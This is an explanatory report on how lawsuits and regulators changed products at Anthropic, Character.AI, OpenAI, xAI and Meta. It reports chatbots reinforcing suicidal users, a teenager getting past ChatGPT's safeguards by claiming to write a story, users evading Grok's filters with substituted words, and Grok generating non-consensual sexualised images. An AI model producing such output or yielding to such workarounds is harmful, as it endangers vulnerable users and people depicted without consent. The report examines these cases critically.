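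## What lawsuits and regulators' cases have changed

Courts can hear claims about copyright infringement, self-harm after chatbot use and sexual images of real people, and all three had led to major cases by December 2026. Earlier claims about social media's harm to minors suggest how the chatbot cases may develop. A lawsuit does not necessarily cause the product changes that follow it, because newspapers, legislators and regulators often take up the same harm at about the same time, and the company may already have been working on a fix.

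### Pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using pirated copies of their books to develop Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, which doesn't require permission under US copyright law. But he found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

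Anthropic settled a copyright case over books used to train Claude for $1.5 billion. At trial, it would have faced damages of up to $150,000 for each book it had wilfully infringed (Hamit, 2026, *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5B copyright settlement*). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*). The total is about 2 percent of the maximum damages, which would have been about $72 billion. A judge gave the deal final approval in July 2026, and it also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files (HotHardware, *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*).

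The settlement equaled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in revenue equal to the settlement every eight days.

Anthropic changed how it obtained books before authors sued it. Alsup's ruling records that it downloaded pirated collections from 2021, but that its staff later became wary of training on them for legal reasons. In February 2024, the company hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. It then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Fear of a lawsuit probably caused the switch, as Shavell's theory of liability predicts. The lawsuit itself cannot have caused it, because the authors sued six months after the hire.

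The lawsuit made Anthropic pay for the old copies and delete them. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) notes that Alsup ruled the company could buy and scan printed books, so replacing the old copies this way was legal, at least in his court. The case changed how Anthropic gets books, but it did not give authors control over whether the company trains on them. If Anthropic buys a second-hand copy of a novel and scans it, the novelist gets no money and is not asked for permission.

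The settlement terms are public, so other developers know what the pirated library cost Anthropic. It is much less clear whether they have deleted similar libraries of their own. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and dozens of copyright cases against AI companies were still pending when the court approved the settlement. Anthropic still faced a $3 billion claim from music publishers and lawsuits from authors who had opted out of the settlement.

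### Teenagers and chatbots

Character Technologies, which is not a frontier developer, runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Families sued the company before they sued OpenAI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued that the product's design drew her son into an emotional and sexual relationship with the chatbot and failed to protect him when he talked about suicide.

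The company made its cheapest changes first. In the week of the lawsuit, it announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, and in December 2024 it described a separate, more restricted model for minors. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

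Garcia's lawsuit was one of several reasons for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat. In the two months before the company announced it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots. The company itself mentioned questions from regulators and reports in the press. Garcia may have started much of this, since she also testified to Congress, but the company adopted the costly ban only after officials had joined in.

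The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, accusing the company of "prioritizing corporate profits over child safety", as quoted by Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, summarises what the complaint alleges about the company's earlier conduct:

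- OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the conversations continued.
- ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did.
- Two months before his death, OpenAI took self-harm off a list of topics that the chatbot had to refuse.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says he broke its terms of service, had thought about suicide since he was 11, and got past the safeguards by claiming to be writing a story. It also says the chatbot pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

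If the first allegation is true, OpenAI had identified the risk and was monitoring it, but had not set up the monitoring to end the conversation or alert an adult. On the day of the lawsuit, the company publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. The controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set limits and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026, OpenAI added software that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so. The lawsuit is the most likely reason for the speed and the choice of features, because the Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and age checks. The FTC's inquiry and the publicity around Raine's death would also have pushed the company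 in that direction. According to Thubron, OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month after tightening them.

It is harder to tell whether the changes made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The company said an updated model behaved as it should in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. These are OpenAI's own tests, and a chatbot that passes them could still fail in a conversation that lasts months.

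A later lawsuit alleges this kind of failure. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that ChatGPT knew his age and never warned them, even though he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died. No court has tested these claims at trial. OpenAI's alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, so they don't protect families who don't know about the feature.

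The number of lawsuits against OpenAI was still growing in late 2026. Seven more families or users sued in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that they say ChatGPT reinforced. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's lawsuit and links to a report on a lawsuit by the state of Florida. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three cases on 16 October, including the Habibs'.

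### Sexual images made by Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X, a feature for altering photographs. Users soon found that Grok would undress people in photographs without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

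At first, Musk laughed at some of the images and praised the growth in X's users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Virginia, which later sued, alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". If so, the company acted like the new garages in New York that were especially lenient while building up a clientele.

Governments reacted within days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, a week after it first contacted X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general also began an investigation, as did the European Commission later in the month. The table shows how Grok changed.

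| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying subscribers can generate images through Grok's account on X | Worldwide |
| By 15 January | Grok's account on X may not edit images of real people into revealing clothing | Worldwide |
| By 15 January | Users can't generate images of real people in revealing clothing | Places where such images are illegal |
| January | The separate Grok app blocks images of real people in revealing attire | Announced by Ofcom after talks with the company |
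| By October | The Grok app blocks pornographic images, and its companion chatbots refuse sexually explicit conversations | Users in the UK |

The first restrictions had gaps. The Media Leader pointed out that a paying user in a country where such images were legal could still make one of a person living in a country where they were illegal. Users had also got round earlier filters by replacing forbidden words with innocent ones. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that after the restrictions took effect, Grok still produced sexualised images even when told that the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on the platform.

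X acted before any regulator had ruled against it, so the threat of a penalty was enough. It is unclear which threat mattered most. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service, but two countries had already blocked Grok. The later restrictions are better evidence of the law's influence, because the company limited them to users with British internet addresses even though pornography is just as unsuitable for children elsewhere. Ofcom secured these changes even though it says gaps in the law on chatbots prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app.

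The formal cases have moved much more slowly than the product has changed. The last update before December to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) still listed the case as open, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography, and was concentrating on illegal content. The EU's investigation was also unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. She notes that X's official risk reports had never assessed Grok, so the company had failed at the first task of risk management.

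On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They say it broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about Grok's safety (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports allegations that the company cut the team testing Grok's safeguards to two or three people, and that fewer than 13,500 of its more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. SpaceX replied that it has zero tolerance for child exploitation and has strengthened its filters.

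If the second allegation is true, a company can technically meet a reporting duty, and look diligent to anyone counting its reports, while giving the authorities little they can use.

### The longer record of social media

The lawsuits against Meta over Facebook and Instagram began earlier and have had larger results. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published leaked research in which the company's staff had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to addict children and had hidden the risks.

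Juries began to side with plaintiffs in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Thousands of other cases were pending, so even awards of a few million dollars each could add up to a very large sum.

The states' trial opened in Oakland in August, and Meta settled in its second week. The judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The widely reported $17 billion is a maximum. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Settles State Lawsuits Over Facebook, Instagram Child Addiction Claims* gives the minimum as $12.1 billion, paid over ten years. The deal also settled claims by states that had not joined the 2023 lawsuit, though reports of the total range from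 47 to 51.

Meta would pay at most about $1.7 billion a year. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so that payment equals about three days of sales. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". She thought some of the product changes would have been hard to obtain through legislation.

Those changes affect how much time young people spend on the apps, which is what Meta sells to advertisers. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. The apps will no longer show them like counts on posts by minors, and Meta must turn off their notifications at night and during school hours. An independent auditor with wide access will check the company's work and may speak directly to the attorneys general.

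The auditor matters because Meta had made safety changes before, including "Take a Break", a feature that nudged young users to close Instagram. At the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, of promoting the feature publicly even though very few teenagers used it. OpenAI's parental controls could also go largely unused, since families have to switch them on.

The settlement also makes some of Meta's terms depend on its competitors. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit falls from two hours to one and Meta pays more. According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta says about $5.3 billion of its payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and paying the same amount between them. Unlike the competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks, Meta's deal sets a minimum that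 applies whatever its rivals do, and adds stricter rules if they follow.

Meta publicly urged its rivals to join, even though it would owe billions of dollars more if they did. Equal restrictions may be worth more than that to Meta, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta may also have expected its rivals to refuse. Joining would cost them billions of dollars and reduce the time young users spend on their platforms, so they have little reason to join unless they fear losing cases of their own.

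### From harm to a changed product

The table compares how long each company took. "Harm" means the first pirated downloads for Anthropic, the death for Character.AI and OpenAI, the launch of the feature for xAI, and the leak of internal research for Meta.

| Company | Harm | First legal step | Main change | Harm to change | Legal step to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | August 2024 | Bought and scanned books, from 2024 | About three years | The change came first |
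| Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | No open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | 21 months | 13 months |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | Over five months | Five weeks |
| xAI | December 2025 | January 2026 | Limits on images of real people, January 2026 | Three weeks | Ten days |
| Meta | September 2021 | October 2023 | Time limits and night block, agreed August 2026 | Almost five years | 34 months |

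How much each company had to give up seems to explain the delays better than how severe the harm was. xAI could switch off part of a new feature within days, and OpenAI could add controls that most users would never notice. Character.AI had to give up a whole group of users, and Meta had to accept that teenagers would use its main products less. Visibility probably mattered too, since anyone could see Grok's images on X, whereas Raine's conversations were private until his parents found them.

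Five companies are too few to establish a rule, and all of them attracted wide attention. Companies that faced similar complaints and changed nothing would be less likely to make the news. The length of each delay also depends on the dates chosen. If Meta's delay were measured from the states' lawsuit to September 2024, when it introduced more restricted accounts for teenagers, it would be 11 months instead of 34.

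Changes have spread to other companies mainly through new rules. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires every operator to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect in December. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta at the same time how they protect users from such tools. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies in general that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. The Grok episode gave politicians a reason to act, and the resulting rules also apply to companies that were not involved.

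There are fewer signs that companies learn from a rival's lawsuit. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, soon after Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors. But Meta had its own reasons to act, since it was about to go on trial in New Mexico and had faced criticism over its chatbots' conversations with children. xAI launched its image feature without restricting it, despite years of public warnings about sexual deepfakes and the Raines' lawsuit four months earlier, which showed that plaintiffs would pursue AI developers over harm to minors.

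### Risks without plaintiffs

Legal pressure could also worsen some risks by drawing effort away from them. For example, engineers who build age checks in response to a lawsuit might otherwise have worked on preventing loss of control. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such a shift.

There is no good public evidence on whether lawsuits have taken staff or computing power from work on other risks. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many people worked on each risk before and after a major lawsuit, and would ideally compare the company with a similar one that nobody sued. None of the companies' published figures on staff or computing power is detailed enough. The allegation about Grok's testing team suggests that xAI had few people working on safeguards, but not that lawsuits took them from other work.

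The available evidence on OpenAI points weakly in the other direction. In the year after the Raines sued, the company moved more computing power to safety and paused training because of cyberattacks and loss of control, risks that had produced far fewer lawsuits. But OpenAI was growing fast, so it could have expanded all its safety work while giving less to loss of control than it would have without the lawsuits.

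Lawsuits are least likely to divert staff from the risks that companies neglected most. OpenAI had no product safeguard against job loss before the Raine case, so it had few people working on that risk whom the lawsuit could pull away. Money is also unlikely to be the main limit, at least at Anthropic, whose book settlement was small compared with its cash reserves. If lawsuits displace other work, they probably do so by taking up the time of senior engineers and managers, and no company reports how that time is divided among risks.
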